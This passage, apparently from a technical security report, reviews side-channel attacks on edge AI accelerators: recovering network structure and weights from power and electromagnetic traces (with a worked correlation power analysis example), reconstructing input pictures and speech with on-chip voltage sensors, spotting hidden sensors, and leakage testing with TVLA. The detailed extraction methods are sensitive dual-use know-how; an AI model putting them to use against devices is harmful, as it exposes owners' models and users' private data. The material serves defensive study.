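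WADJET also doesn't address physical attacks, side channels, deliberately induced faults or attempts to stop the device from working. It fixes the addresses that a job uses but doesn't protect the data stored there. Malware could swap the picture in DRAM, and the gate would release the job as designed, but the job would classify the wrong picture.

A separate authority is hard to justify for the roadside camera, which repeats the same job on every frame. A simpler option is to build the two buffer addresses and the picture size into the FPGA fabric, so that software controls little more than a start bit. The wiring in El-Hadedy's design similarly limits each of the accelerator's data ports to its own 128 MB of memory. Fixed addresses would stop software from redirecting the accelerator and would add almost no area or power consumption. They wouldn't prevent repeated jobs, but classifying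 the same picture twice does little harm. The operator would still have to stop malware from reloading the fabric, and protect the pictures and answers in DRAM by other means.

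## Recovering a model's structure and weights from power use and electromagnetic emissions

Fixing addresses in the fabric limits what software can do, but a thief with the camera on a workbench can attack it without software. The power a chip draws depends on the values it processes. The changing currents also create a weak electromagnetic (EM) field, which a small probe can pick up just outside the chip. A trace is a recording of either signal during a computation. Encrypting the flash chip doesn't stop this attack, because the accelerator has to compute with decrypted weights.

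### What the switching reveals

The quantised neuron from the start of this report has weights 5, −3 and 1, inputs 6, 2 and 4, and a bias of 3. Suppose the circuit keeps the running total in an 8-bit register that starts at zero:

| Step | New total | In binary | Bits that are 1 | Bits that switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 × 6 | 30 | 00011110 | 4 | 4 |
| Add −3 × 2 | 24 | 00011000 | 2 | 2 |
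| Add 1 × 4 | 28 | 00011100 | 3 | 1 |
| Add the bias | 31 | 00011111 | 5 | 2 |

A value's Hamming weight is the number of its bits that are 1. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that differ, which is also the number that switch when one value replaces the other. In *BarraCUDA*, a study of Nvidia's Jetson boards, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) explain that Hamming weight usually predicts the signal when a value travels over a bus, and Hamming distance predicts it when a new value overwrites an old one in a register.

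Neither number identifies the value. Of the 256 possible 8-bit values, 70 have a Hamming weight of 4, so a perfect reading of 4 would still leave 70 candidates. An attacker narrows them down by measuring the device as it applies the same model weight to many different inputs.

### Structure and weights need different attacks

A network's structure is a short list of choices, such as the type and size of each layer. A large layer keeps the accelerator busy for longer than a small one, and such differences are big enough to show in a single trace. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) describes this as simple analysis, in which the attacker reads patterns directly from one or a few traces.

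Changing one weight barely affects the trace, and a network can have millions of weights, so an attacker has to analyze many traces statistically to recover them. The attacker must first know the network's structure, which determines when the circuit uses each weight.

### Guessing one weight at a time

The usual method is correlation power analysis, or correlation EM analysis when the signal comes from a probe.

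1. Record traces while the device processes different inputs that the attacker knows.
2. Guess a value for one weight, and calculate the running total that this guess would produce for each input.
3. Predict the signal from the Hamming weight or distance of each total.
4. Calculate how closely the predictions follow the readings.
5. Repeat for every possible value of the weight, and keep the best match.

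The measure in step 4 is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If *h* is the prediction for a trace, *p* is the reading, and *h̄* and *p̄* are their averages, then

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²]

It runs from −1 to 1, and random predictions give a value near 0. Suppose an attacker wants the neuron's first weight and records five traces with inputs of 1, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The readings below are invented and include noise. The last three columns give the predicted Hamming weight of the product for three guesses.

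| Input | Reading | Guess 3 | Guess 5 | Guess 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 52.8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 53.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 54.6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 13 | 52.1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Correlation | | −0.50 | 0.99 | −0.06 |

For a guess of 5, the formula gives 4.8/√(6 × 3.94) = 0.99, so the attacker keeps 5, the correct value. The readings are all above 50 and the predictions are all below 6, but differences in scale and starting level don't affect the correlation, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power one switching bit uses.

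Some guesses tie because doubling a number moves its bits one place to the left without changing how many are 1. Weights of 3 and 6, for example, always give the same predicted Hamming weight. The attacker can keep both guesses until the next product is added, which usually produces totals with different bits.

Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can calculate the first total and guess the second weight in the same way. The same set of traces works for every weight. A wrong guess makes the later totals for that neuron wrong, although falling correlations would usually reveal the mistake. To attack the second layer, the attacker needs the first layer's outputs, and calculating them requires nearly all of that layer's weights.

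An attacker could easily learn the network's exact inputs by probing the memory wires, because the camera's pictures pass through DRAM unencrypted.

### How many traces it takes

In a real device the correct guess may have a correlation of only 0.01, and random variation can push a wrong guess above that if there are too few traces. Side-channel engineers use a rule of thumb, usually credited to the textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* by Mangard, Oswald and Popp:

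traces needed ≈ 28/*ρ*²

Here *ρ* is the correlation for the correct guess. The rule follows from how much correlations vary by chance. With *n* traces, the gap between the correlations for the correct guess and a wrong one averages *ρ*, with a standard deviation of about √(2/*n*). For the wrong guess to have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the higher correlation, *ρ* must be 3.72 standard deviations. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 3.72²/*ρ*², or about 28/*ρ*².

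With a correlation of 0.01, an attacker therefore needs about 280,000 traces. Collecting them would take 140 seconds if the attacker could feed pictures to the camera's accelerator at its full speed of 1,995 per second and record a trace for each one. At the camera's normal 30 pictures per second, it would take 2.6 hours.

The correlation depends on how much else is happening on the chip. If *k* similar circuits switch independently at the same moment and the attacker is targeting only one, the correlation is at most 1/√*k*. The rule then gives a minimum of 28*k* traces, which doubles when the number of parallel circuits doubles. With ten thousand circuits, the correlation would be at most 0.01 even with perfect equipment. Noise from the processor, the power supply and the measuring equipment lowers it further. Placing a probe close to the target circuit helps because the probe picks up less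 activity from the rest of the chip.

Heavily folding a layer saves area and power on a small device, but it also tends to make the layer's weights easier to recover. The folded layer uses few multipliers at a time, so each one contributes more of the signal.

Consistent timing also makes these attacks easier. If a calculation happens slightly earlier in one trace than in another, readings taken at the same point in both traces capture different calculations. FPGA accelerators and microcontrollers have fairly regular timing. A graphics processor schedules its work less predictably, so the attacker has to line up the traces before comparing them.

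When a FINN pipeline processes a long batch, all its layers are active at once, each on a different picture. Lomet and colleagues note that attacks are easier while the pipeline is filling because there is less noise. The roadside camera is idle between frames, so its pipeline fills from empty for every picture. This gives an attacker less noisy traces of the first layer, but only 30 per second.

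### Recognising the structure

If the designer picked a well-known network, the attacker only has to recognise it. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a Jetson Nano running one of 15 popular image networks. An EM probe above the chip recorded a single trace. The researchers could easily tell many of the networks apart by eye from their patterns and running times, and they also trained a classifier to do so. However, they slowed the graphics processor to 76 MHz, less than a tenth of its top speed, and used the same board for training and testing. The attack also can't identify a network outside those 15.

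A layer-by-layer method doesn't need such a list. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU on a Coral development board. They removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip in a 10 by 10 grid, and placed an EM probe where the signal at 500 MHz was strongest. They also used the scan to infer the chip's clock speed, which Google hadn't published.

They considered 5,528 possible settings for each layer, covering its type, size, activation function and other details. Every layer's signal also depends on the layers before it, because they determine the size of its input. Preparing a reference trace for every combination would take about 5,528 traces for one layer and 30.6 million for two. Kurian and colleagues avoided this by working on one layer at a time:

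1. They recorded the unknown network's trace.
2. They ran small test networks with each possible first layer on the board, and recorded those too.
3. They slid each test trace along the unknown one and kept the setting with the highest correlation.
4. They fixed that layer, tried every setting for the second, and continued until they reached the end of the trace.

A 50-layer network would need about 276,000 test networks, which is slow but feasible to automate. Kurian and colleagues report 99.91% accuracy on networks that included MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. When two branches of a network merge, the trace shows the merging step but not clearly which earlier layer supplied the second branch, so the attacker has to work that out separately.

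The attack requires physical access and the ability to load other models onto the same board. This is easy on a development kit, but secure boot on a finished product might prevent it. The attack does not recover weights. The same group's later paper, *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), proposes a defence against attackers who already know the structure and want the weights. Shipman, who wrote North Carolina State University's announcement of *TPUXtract*, says the researchers told Google about the weakness.

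On FPGAs, the attacker may also need to know how the designer built the circuit. Lomet and colleagues tried to recover the folding and the number of bits per value in FINN designs. They built eight versions of a small digit-recognition network, combining four amounts of folding with 4-bit or 6-bit values. They recorded 800 traces of each version using a voltage sensor in the FPGA fabric rather than a probe.

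Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, reduced each trace from about 129,000 readings to 40 numbers. Classifiers were then trained on 5,120 traces and tested on the other 1,280. The better classifier was right 96.7% of the time when given one trace and 99.96% when given an average of four, even though Linux was running on the processor cores.

Those figures measure how well an attacker could tell apart eight versions of a network they already knew. In each version, every layer used the same folding and number of bits, whereas designers often fold each layer differently. The result shows that these settings leak, but not that an attacker could recover them from an unfamiliar product. Knowing the settings would help with a later attack on the weights, which Lomet and colleagues didn't attempt.

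An attacker can also recover a network's whole structure from a signal measured inside the chip. In *MERCURY*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) put a voltage sensor beside Nvidia's open-source accelerator on an FPGA. They trained a model on traces from 160 random networks with between 2 and 16 layers. This model converted the trace of a single inference into a list of the network's layers, with an error rate below 1%.

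### Recovering weights from microcontrollers and FPGAs

Weight recovery began with chips that were much simpler and far slower than modern accelerators. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) used EM signals and timing to attack networks on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3. A microcontroller performs multiplications one at a time, so each weight affects the trace at a separate moment. According to Kurian and colleagues, *CSI NN* recovered the weights, number of layers and neurons, and activation functions of simple fully connected networks. They also report that it didn't recover biases and failed to recover weights on the 32-bit chip. The researchers also had to open the chip's package.

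Later experiments targeted FPGAs, and many used circuits that the researchers had built themselves. Karazuba, writing for the chip company Rambus, quotes a North Carolina State team that needed only 200 traces to attack a binarised network on a SAKURA-X board. The team's circuit ran at 24 MHz, and Kurian and colleagues note that the team already knew the network's structure. In three other attacks on home-made FPGA accelerators, listed by Yan and colleagues, the attackers needed between 10,000 and 60,000 runs.

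Kurian and colleagues list a 2020 EM attack on a binarised network running on a PYNQ-Z1, a board with the same chip as the roadside camera. The attack recovered the network's structure, weights and biases, but it assumed that the settings fell within a limited range and left many possibilities to search. The camera's FINN design is a different circuit, so the same attack might not work on it, but the result gives the operator reason not to assume that binary weights are safe.

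An attacker needs to test only two values for each binary weight. But FINN adds several products in one step, so the measured signal depends on a group of weights. The attacker can guess the whole group together, which doubles the number of candidates with each extra weight, or guess one weight and treat the others as noise, which requires more traces.

In *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP and Attack Surface Exploration*, Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) targeted a commercial product, the DPU. "Encrypted" in the title refers to the DPU's source code. The DPU used 8-bit numbers and ran at 320 MHz, more than ten times as fast as several earlier FPGA targets.

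Before guessing weights, the attackers had to find out how the hidden circuit divides its work. Lomet and colleagues report that EM measurements revealed how the DPU splits its inputs and which channels and pixels it processes in parallel. According to Kurian and colleagues, the attack recovered the order of the layers and the weights of the first two layers of a convolutional network, but missed details such as padding, strides and activation functions.

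*Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware* describes SNATCH, an attack that recovers part of a network's structure. SNATCH is trained on EM traces of a DPU on a copy of the victim's device, then identifies the layers of a network on the victim's device. The researchers tested it on networks that weren't in its training data.

An attacker could copy a DPU's entire model more easily by probing the memory wires than by analyzing EM emissions, so EM analysis is worthwhile only if the owner encrypts that memory.

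### BarraCUDA on the Jetson boards

*BarraCUDA* provides the most detailed evidence of what weight recovery requires on a fast commercial chip. Horvath and colleagues attacked a network based on EfficientNet, a widely used image network, on two Jetson boards running at full speed. They removed the heat sinks, cooled the boards with a fan, and held an EM probe near capacitors in the power supply. They knew the network's structure and had an identical board to practise on.

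Nvidia doesn't publish the code its software generates for each layer, so the researchers first disassembled the compiled program to see how it added up the products. They then used a standard leakage test on the practice board to find when each weight affected the signal.

The Jetson Nano used 16-bit floating-point weights. Horvath and colleagues limited their search to values between −5 and 5, which left about 35,000 candidates for each weight. If each wrong candidate had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking above the right one, a few would still do so, so the rule of thumb is slightly optimistic here. Some weights needed far fewer traces than others, but 20 million were enough for every weight the researchers tested. Each trace of the first layer contained 400,000 readings, so 20 million traces would fill 8 terabytes at one byte per reading.

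Collecting the traces took ten days, and aligning them took another day or two. If the ten days covered all 20 million traces, the equipment recorded about 23 per second. At that rate, the 280,000 traces in the camera example would take more than three hours to record, because the equipment would be slower than the accelerator.

The table compares the trace counts with the correlation that the rule of thumb would imply:

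| Target | Weights recovered | Traces | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised network on a SAKURA-X FPGA board | Secret weights | 200 | 0.37 |
| Three home-made FPGA accelerators | Varied, from one multiplication to a whole model | 10,000–60,000 | 0.05–0.02 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights | First layer | 300,000 on average, 3 million at most | 0.01–0.003 |
| Jetson Nano, 16-bit weights | First two layers | Up to 20 million | 0.001 |

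The Orin Nano is the newer and larger of the two Jetson boards, but the attack needed fewer traces on it. Processing 16 images at a time instead of one increased the number of threads from 512 to 7,232 and the number of traces needed from 300,000 to 500,000. Horvath and colleagues explain that only a limited number of threads can run at once, so most of the extra ones take longer to finish.

The attack on the Orin stopped after the first layer for a different reason. The chip multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products in a single instruction, so the attacker sees only the combined result and has to guess four weights together, with about 4.3 billion candidates. The first layer didn't have this problem because its input had only one channel.

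The attacker can avoid the problem by choosing inputs that make three of the four values zero, so that only one weight affects the result. This worked on a separate network with one fully connected layer, where the researchers controlled the layer's inputs directly. In a deeper layer, the attacker would have to find images that produce zeros in the right places, and Horvath and colleagues say it is still unclear whether that would work in practice.

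An attacker can also use random pictures and keep only the suitable traces. ReLU helps by producing many zeros. If each value were zero half the time, independently of the others, one trace in eight would have zeros in three chosen places. Collecting 300,000 useful traces would then take 2.4 million recordings.

Horvath and colleagues report extracting 9,564 parameters from EfficientNet on the Jetson Nano, about 0.2% of the 5.3 million in the model's standard version. At their rate of one 16-bit weight every six minutes, calculating all 5.3 million would take one machine 60 years. The calculations can run in parallel, so 1,000 machines could in theory finish in about three weeks. The researchers say a full extraction was beyond their own resources but not those of a well-funded company or government.

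Even that estimate is uncertain because it assumes that the attack keeps working in deeper layers and that errors don't build up. Nobody has yet shown either on a network of this size. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access, which many owners of edge devices can't do.

### What part of a model is worth to a thief

Potluri and Koushanfar distinguish an exact copy from an approximate one that behaves much like the original. None of the attacks on commercial chips described above has produced an exact copy of a large network.

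Yan and colleagues argue that the structure alone is valuable because a competitor can build on it at little extra cost. This is plausible when a company has spent heavily on designing an unusual network, but much less convincing when the structure is already public, as it is for the roadside camera and the 15 networks tested on the Jetson Nano.

The first few layers of weights are worth even less by themselves. Early layers in image networks tend to detect simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and anyone can download a trained network with similar layers. The later layers, which learn from the owner's data, are usually the expensive part, and a thief with only the first two layers would still have to train the rest.

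Training the rest is easier if the thief has the camera, because the thief could show it many pictures, record its answers, and train another network to imitate them. At full speed, the camera could label 172 million pictures a day. Knowing the structure would help the thief design the imitation, and stolen early layers would give its training a starting point. But the answers alone might be enough to make a useful copy, so it is unclear how much the side channel would add. Potluri and Koushanfar call for research on the trade-off between an attacker's effort and the accuracy of the copy.

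They also found that about 64% of the work on stealing models from hardware concerned chips that compute one step at a time, even though most commercial accelerators work in parallel. Low trace counts from slow research circuits are therefore weak evidence that a fast product is easy to attack, and the difficulty of the Jetson attack is weak evidence that a heavily folded FPGA design is hard to attack.

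If Starbleed works on the camera's Zynq-7020, it would be quicker than power and EM analysis, recovering every weight exactly in about two hours. Power and EM analysis would take specialist skill and probably weeks of preparation, and might still not recover the complete model. The operator should therefore fix the weaknesses in bitstream protection before using chip area for side-channel defences. If the operator moves to a newer chip with properly configured encryption, side-channel analysis becomes one of the few remaining ways to get exact weights from a stolen camera.

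## Recovering the input data with voltage sensors on the chip

An attacker can combine millions of power traces to find a model's weights because they stay the same for years, but a picture may pass through the accelerator only once. Researchers have still recovered pictures and sound recordings from power use. They mostly did so without a probe, because an FPGA's own logic can measure the chip's supply voltage.

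### How a delay line measures voltage

A time-to-digital converter (TDC) detects a drop in supply voltage by measuring how far a signal edge, a change from 0 to 1, travels down a delay line in one clock period. The line is a chain of similar stages, each with a flip-flop attached. At the end of the period, all the flip-flops record at the same moment, giving 1s for the stages the edge has passed and 0s for the rest. The reading is the number of 1s, which falls when the voltage drops because the edge moves more slowly.

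In *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2021), Moini, Tian and colleagues built a 256-stage delay line from the carry chain, the fast wiring that FPGAs provide for addition. On an Artix-7 chip, each stage took about 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The edge could pass 800 stages in one 20,000-picosecond period of their 50 MHz clock, so an adjustable delay in front of the line uses up most of that time.

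Suppose this delay takes 16,800 picoseconds. The edge then has 3,200 picoseconds left and passes 128 stages. If a voltage dip slows all the logic by 0.5%, the first delay grows to 16,884 picoseconds and each stage takes 25.125, so the edge passes only 124 stages. Most of that change comes from the first delay, so the delay makes the sensor more sensitive as well as keeping the edge within the line. The attacker has to adjust the delay for each chip, and again after a large change in temperature.

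An older sensor, the ring oscillator, is a loop of logic whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1, faster at higher voltages. Counting the flips takes many clock cycles, whereas a TDC gives a reading every cycle.

### Why circuits with no shared wires affect each other

Two circuits in the same fabric can have no signal wire in common and still draw current through the same supply network, which runs from the board through the chip's package to a metal grid. That network has a small resistance *R* and inductance *L*, so a current *I* lowers the voltage by roughly

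*R* × *I* + *L* × (rate of change of *I*)

A busy circuit causes a voltage dip that is deepest nearby but reaches the rest of the chip. Keeping that circuit and the voltage sensor in separate regions blocks ordinary signals between them but doesn't stop the dip from reaching the sensor.

Moini and colleagues tested the effect of distance on a ZCU104 board by recovering the same picture with the sensor in two places. They compared the recovered picture with the original using the same correlation coefficient that attackers use to find weights, calculated over the pixels. The correlation was 0.79 when the sensor was next to the accelerator and 0.66 when it was on the opposite side of the chip. On one of Amazon's F1 machines, it fell from 0.72 to 0.55.

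### Why the first layer is the exposed point

Only the first layer processes the raw image. Later layers receive mixtures of many pixels, which are much harder to turn back into the image.

The first layer also takes the pixels in a known order. In the accelerator that Moini and colleagues attacked, one pixel enters per clock cycle, row by row, and the circuit adds or subtracts the nine pixels in the current 3×3 window. A 28×28-pixel picture takes 784 cycles, so the 400th reading corresponds to the eighth pixel of the fifteenth row. White pixels, with values near 255, cause more switching in the adders than black pixels, with values near 0. The voltage trace is therefore a noisy, slightly blurred copy of the picture with its rows joined end to end.

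FINN's first layer also processes the image row by row, so the roadside camera's design has the same weakness. Folding spreads the computation for each position over several clock cycles, which gives the attacker more readings per pixel.

### From an oscilloscope to a sensor in the fabric

Wei and colleagues showed in 2018 that a binarised network's power use could reveal its input. According to Moini and colleagues, Wei's team put a 1-ohm resistor in the power supply of a SAKURA-G research board and measured the voltage across it with an oscilloscope. The team recovered handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, but the attack required connecting equipment to the board.

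Moini and colleagues replaced the oscilloscope with a TDC. Their victim was also a binarised network for MNIST digits, running at 50 to 120 MHz, depending on the board. For each picture, they took these steps:

1. They recorded the voltage while the network applied its first filter to the picture, and repeated this many times.
2. They averaged the recordings to reduce noise, and subtracted a running average to remove slow drifts in the supply.
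3. They chose a threshold and marked each pixel as digit or background, depending on which side its reading fell.
4. They used standard image software to clean up stray pixels.

The best result on a local board was the correlation of 0.79, after 3,000 runs of the same picture. The digit became recognisable after about 200 runs. At 30 pictures per second, the scene in front of the roadside camera would have to stay exactly the same for 100 seconds to supply 3,000 runs, or for about 7 seconds to supply 200. The threshold also works much better for white digits on a black background than for a street.

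### Training a network to redraw the input

Later attacks avoid the repeated runs through more preparation. One is Power2Picture, which Meyers and colleagues published in 2023 and Meyers (2026) reprints in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*. The attacker runs known pictures on a practice board, records the traces, and uses them to train a generator, a neural network that turns a trace into a picture. The generator can then recover an input picture from a single trace recorded on the victim's board.

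The researchers attacked a complete small network, LeNet, which they built with FINN and ran at 50 MHz on a PYNQ-Z1. The roadside camera uses the same tool and chip. Five TDCs sat beside the accelerator. The researchers used a second board as the target and recompiled the design for it, which changes the layout. They trained on 60,000 pictures and tested on 10,000 others.

They measured success by giving each recovered picture to the original network and checking whether it chose the right class. The table shows the better of two training methods in each case:

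| Target | Original pictures classified correctly | Recovered pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, PYNQ-Z1 at 25°C | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Digits, PYNQ-Z1 at 70°C | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Digits, PYNQ-Z1, victim with different weights | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| Clothing, PYNQ-Z1 at 25°C | 88.0% | 65.0% |
| Digits, ZCU104 | 98.9% | 55.1% |
| Digits, ZCU104, practice and attack on one board | 98.9% | 73.0% |

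Temperature and the victim's exact weights hardly affect the attack, but the chip does. Meyers suggests that the attack worked less well on the ZCU104 because its voltage varies less as the accelerator runs.

The 96.4% overstates how much of each picture the attacker recovered. A generator trained only on digits will tend to draw a digit whatever the trace contains, so a clear 7 shows that the class leaked but not that the victim's 7 had that shape. The recovered digits averaged 0.62 in structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The attacker also needs training pictures that resemble the victim's.

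### Recovering speech

*Talking Traces*, a 2026 study by Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori that also appears in the thesis, applies the method to sound. It targets two speech-recognition networks, again built with FINN and running at 50 MHz. The recordings came from a public set of about 106,000 one-second clips, each containing one of 35 words.

One network took the raw sound wave as input, and the other took a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. The spectrogram has 80 by 81 values, about eight times as many as an MNIST digit. In the spectrogram network, the first layer finished after about 15,000 of the run's roughly 180,000 sensor readings. The attacker's network takes in 20,000 readings, which suggests that the attack relies mainly on the first layer here too.

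Meyers reports that people can understand the words when the researchers turn the recovered spectrograms back into sound. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the victim's network and weights. The researchers also recorded ten traces of every clip and tried averaging them and using them individually. They acknowledge that an attacker would not normally get ten traces of the same private clip.

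The published examples come from a version of the attack in which a second generative network refines the spectrogram, so some of the detail may come from that network's training rather than from the voltage measurements. The attack can identify which of 35 familiar words someone spoke, which is a privacy loss for a voice-controlled device, but it hasn't recovered open conversation.

### How much of the colour pictures is real

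Etim and colleagues describe their October 2026 attack as the first to use sensors on the chip to produce full-scale colour versions of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The victim network's input images are 224 by 224 pixels, which is 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit has.

The victim circuit was a single filter, running alone at 25 MHz with an amplified signal. Power2Picture recovered digits while a complete network ran at twice that speed, so in principle the attack requires neither a 25 MHz clock nor an isolated filter. But images of digits are mostly black and white, and none of these experiments shows that a photograph could be recovered despite the extra noise.

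The sensor's buffer could hold readings for only half a picture, so the victim had to process the same picture twice, and the researchers joined the halves by hand. Capturing one picture took about 33 minutes, nearly all of it spent copying readings off the board. The researchers expect a faster connection to cut this to under a second. Because of the delay, they reconstructed only five photographs.

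If the accelerator processes red, green and blue one after another, the attacker can measure each separately and recover the colours directly. If it processes them together, which is more common in fast designs, the attacker gets only a grey image and uses a trained model to guess the colours.

To separate measurement from guesswork, Etim and colleagues compared the grey picture with the original photograph before and after colouring. They used structural similarity and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the error falls:

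PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(1 / typical error)

Here the typical error is the root mean square difference between pixel values, as a fraction of the full brightness range. They also shrank each original to 222 by 222 pixels, the size of the first layer's output, and enlarged it again to find the best score possible at that resolution. These are averages over the five photographs:

| Picture compared with the original | PSNR | Structural similarity |
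|---|---|---|
| Original, shrunk and enlarged | 28.25 dB | 0.781 |
| Grey picture from the sensor | 14.25 dB | 0.417 |
| The same, with learned colouring | 14.21 dB | 0.417 |
| Separate measurements of red, green and blue | 14.77 dB | 0.426 |

Colouring the pictures made them look more convincing but no more accurate, and it lowered both scores on three of the five. Etim and colleagues state that most of that colour came from the program rather than the chip. Only the separate measurements recovered colour from the chip, and the pictures made from them scored barely better on average than the grey ones.

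A score near 14 dB means a typical error of about a fifth of the brightness range. A blank grey rectangle would score 12 dB against a photograph whose brightness has a standard deviation of a quarter of the range. The sensor picks up shapes that a blank rectangle lacks, but its score is only about 2 dB higher.

The reconstructions also assume that brighter pixels always use more power, but circuits don't behave that way. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) lists Hamming weight (the number of 1 bits in a value) and Hamming distance (the number of bits that differ between two values) among the usual models of power use. Brightness levels 127 and 128 look the same to a person, but 127 (01111111) has a Hamming weight of 7 and 128 (10000000) has a weight of 1. Etim and colleagues therefore call the reconstructions a best case.

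Their second attack assumes, more realistically, that an attacker can recover only the number of 1s in each pixel's binary value. A trained network then uses these counts to identify the subject of the picture. In software tests with perfect counts, five types of network chose the correct class out of 1,000 for 59% to 74% of 50,000 photographs. With real sensor readings, the best network correctly identified four of nine photographs. Each of the six high-contrast photographs was recognised by at least one network, but an attacker wouldn't know which network was right. No network recognised any of the three low-contrast photographs.

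Tests with simple patterns fit these results. The sensor captured large black and white blocks well, but finer checkerboards came out damaged and smooth shading turned into bands. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a sensor on the chip can recover the coarse shapes in a high-contrast picture under favourable conditions, but not that it can reconstruct a picture in full colour.

### What this means for a medical sensor or a home camera

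Learning which of a few categories an input belongs to is easier than recovering the input itself. A heart monitor might sort heartbeats into normal and irregular, and a hidden sensor would need to distinguish only those two. Etim and colleagues give the example of learning whether a medical image shows a malignant or benign condition. None of these experiments used medical data, and the sensors described would be poorly suited to scans that differ only in faint shades of grey.

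A home camera often films the same room for hours, which lets an attacker average many nearly identical pictures. Averaging would make the furniture clearer and blur anyone walking past. Etim and colleagues warn that successive video frames are only roughly alike, but they didn't measure the error this causes. A voice-controlled device with a short list of commands looks more exposed, because *Talking Traces* tested a similar case.

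These attacks require a hostile circuit on the device's own chip, and that circuit has to send out the data it collects. To reconstruct one picture, Etim and colleagues copied six recordings of 4 MiB each, which together were about 167 times the size of the picture. An owner might notice that much extra traffic. A circuit that worked out the picture's category on the chip would need to send only a few bits.

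### Searching a design for sensors

An owner who has the finished netlist can search it for sensors before loading the design. Meyers explains that delay sensors rely on a path so long that the signal doesn't reach every flip-flop before the clock ticks. Ordinary designs avoid such paths because they cause errors.

The checks below follow from how each sensor works. They aren't results from a tested scanning tool.

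| Sensor | What to look for | How it could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Ring oscillator | A loop of logic with no flip-flop in it | The attacker adds a latch or flip-flop to the loop |
| TDC | A carry chain with a flip-flop on every stage and no sum that anything uses | The attacker disguises the chain as a working adder |
| Routing delay sensor | A clock signal wired to the data inputs of many flip-flops | The attacker uses an ordinary signal that switches regularly |
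| Ordinary arithmetic with too fast a clock | Paths that fail the timing check, and clocks that a block can change | The clock speeds up only after the device starts |

A search for TDCs would miss the routing delay sensor. It sends a clock edge along many ordinary wires of slightly different lengths, so it needs no carry chain or fixed position on the chip. Meyers says this makes it harder to detect. It is also easier to fit on a crowded chip. In the speech experiment, four routing delay sensors fit on a PYNQ-Z2 beside the full accelerator, but TDCs wouldn't fit.

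The timing report is the most general check because it detects late signals rather than a particular circuit shape. Designers can set the timing tool to ignore certain paths, often for good reasons, but one of these exceptions could hide a sensor. The owner should ask for the reason behind each exception and find out which blocks can change a clock's speed, because an arithmetic circuit that passes the check at 100 MHz could become a sensor at 200 MHz.

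Design tools may conceal the logic inside an encrypted block, so the owner can check only the signals and clocks that enter it. The practical alternative is to deny the block access to the network and to any memory that other software can read. A search of the fabric also misses sensors built into the board or chip, such as the current monitors that *AmpereBleed* read through Linux. The owner has to remove these sensors or restrict which software can read them.

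## Reducing leakage and testing whether it worked

An owner can keep hidden sensors out of the fabric and stop software from reading the board's current monitors, but can't stop a thief from holding a probe over the chip. The remaining option is to change how the accelerator computes so that the attacker learns less from the readings. Such changes use extra area, time or energy, and the owner needs to test whether they work.

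### The fixed-versus-random test

The standard check is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). It looks for any link between the data and the signal, without trying a particular attack. An engineer records two groups of traces. For the first group the device processes one fixed input over and over, and for the second it gets a new random input each time. At every moment in the trace, the engineer then calculates

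*t* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁²/*N*₁ + *σ*₂²/*N*₂)

Here *μ* is a group's average reading at that moment, *σ* is its standard deviation and *N* is its number of traces. By convention, a score above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak.

Suppose an engineer takes 10,000 traces, half in each group. The readings average 50.03 for the fixed input and 50.00 for the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The denominator is √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02, so *t* = 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and the device passes. With 100,000 traces, the denominator shrinks to 0.0063. If the gap of 0.03 is real, the expected score is about 4.7, and the same device fails.

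The gap might not be real, because a score at least that far from zero occurs by chance about 13% of the time. More traces would show whether it is, because a real leak's score grows with the square root of the number of traces. For the same reason, a pass holds only for the number of traces taken. At the roadside camera's full speed, a pass at 100,000 traces covers only an attacker who records for up to 50 seconds.

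Long traces also produce false alarms. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) gives the chance of a false alarm at the 4.5 threshold as about 6.8 in a million for each moment tested. A trace with 400,000 readings from a device that leaks nothing would therefore be expected to give two or three false alarms. Repeating the test and counting only the moments that fail both times removes nearly all of them.

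It also helps to run the test with the defence switched off. If the unprotected device passes too, the probe is in the wrong place or the engineer has taken too few traces.

### Why a pass doesn't rule out an attack

The *t*-test compares averages. If the readings are always 50 for one input and alternate between 48 and 52 for another, both groups average 50 and the score is near zero, although anyone looking at the readings could tell the groups apart.

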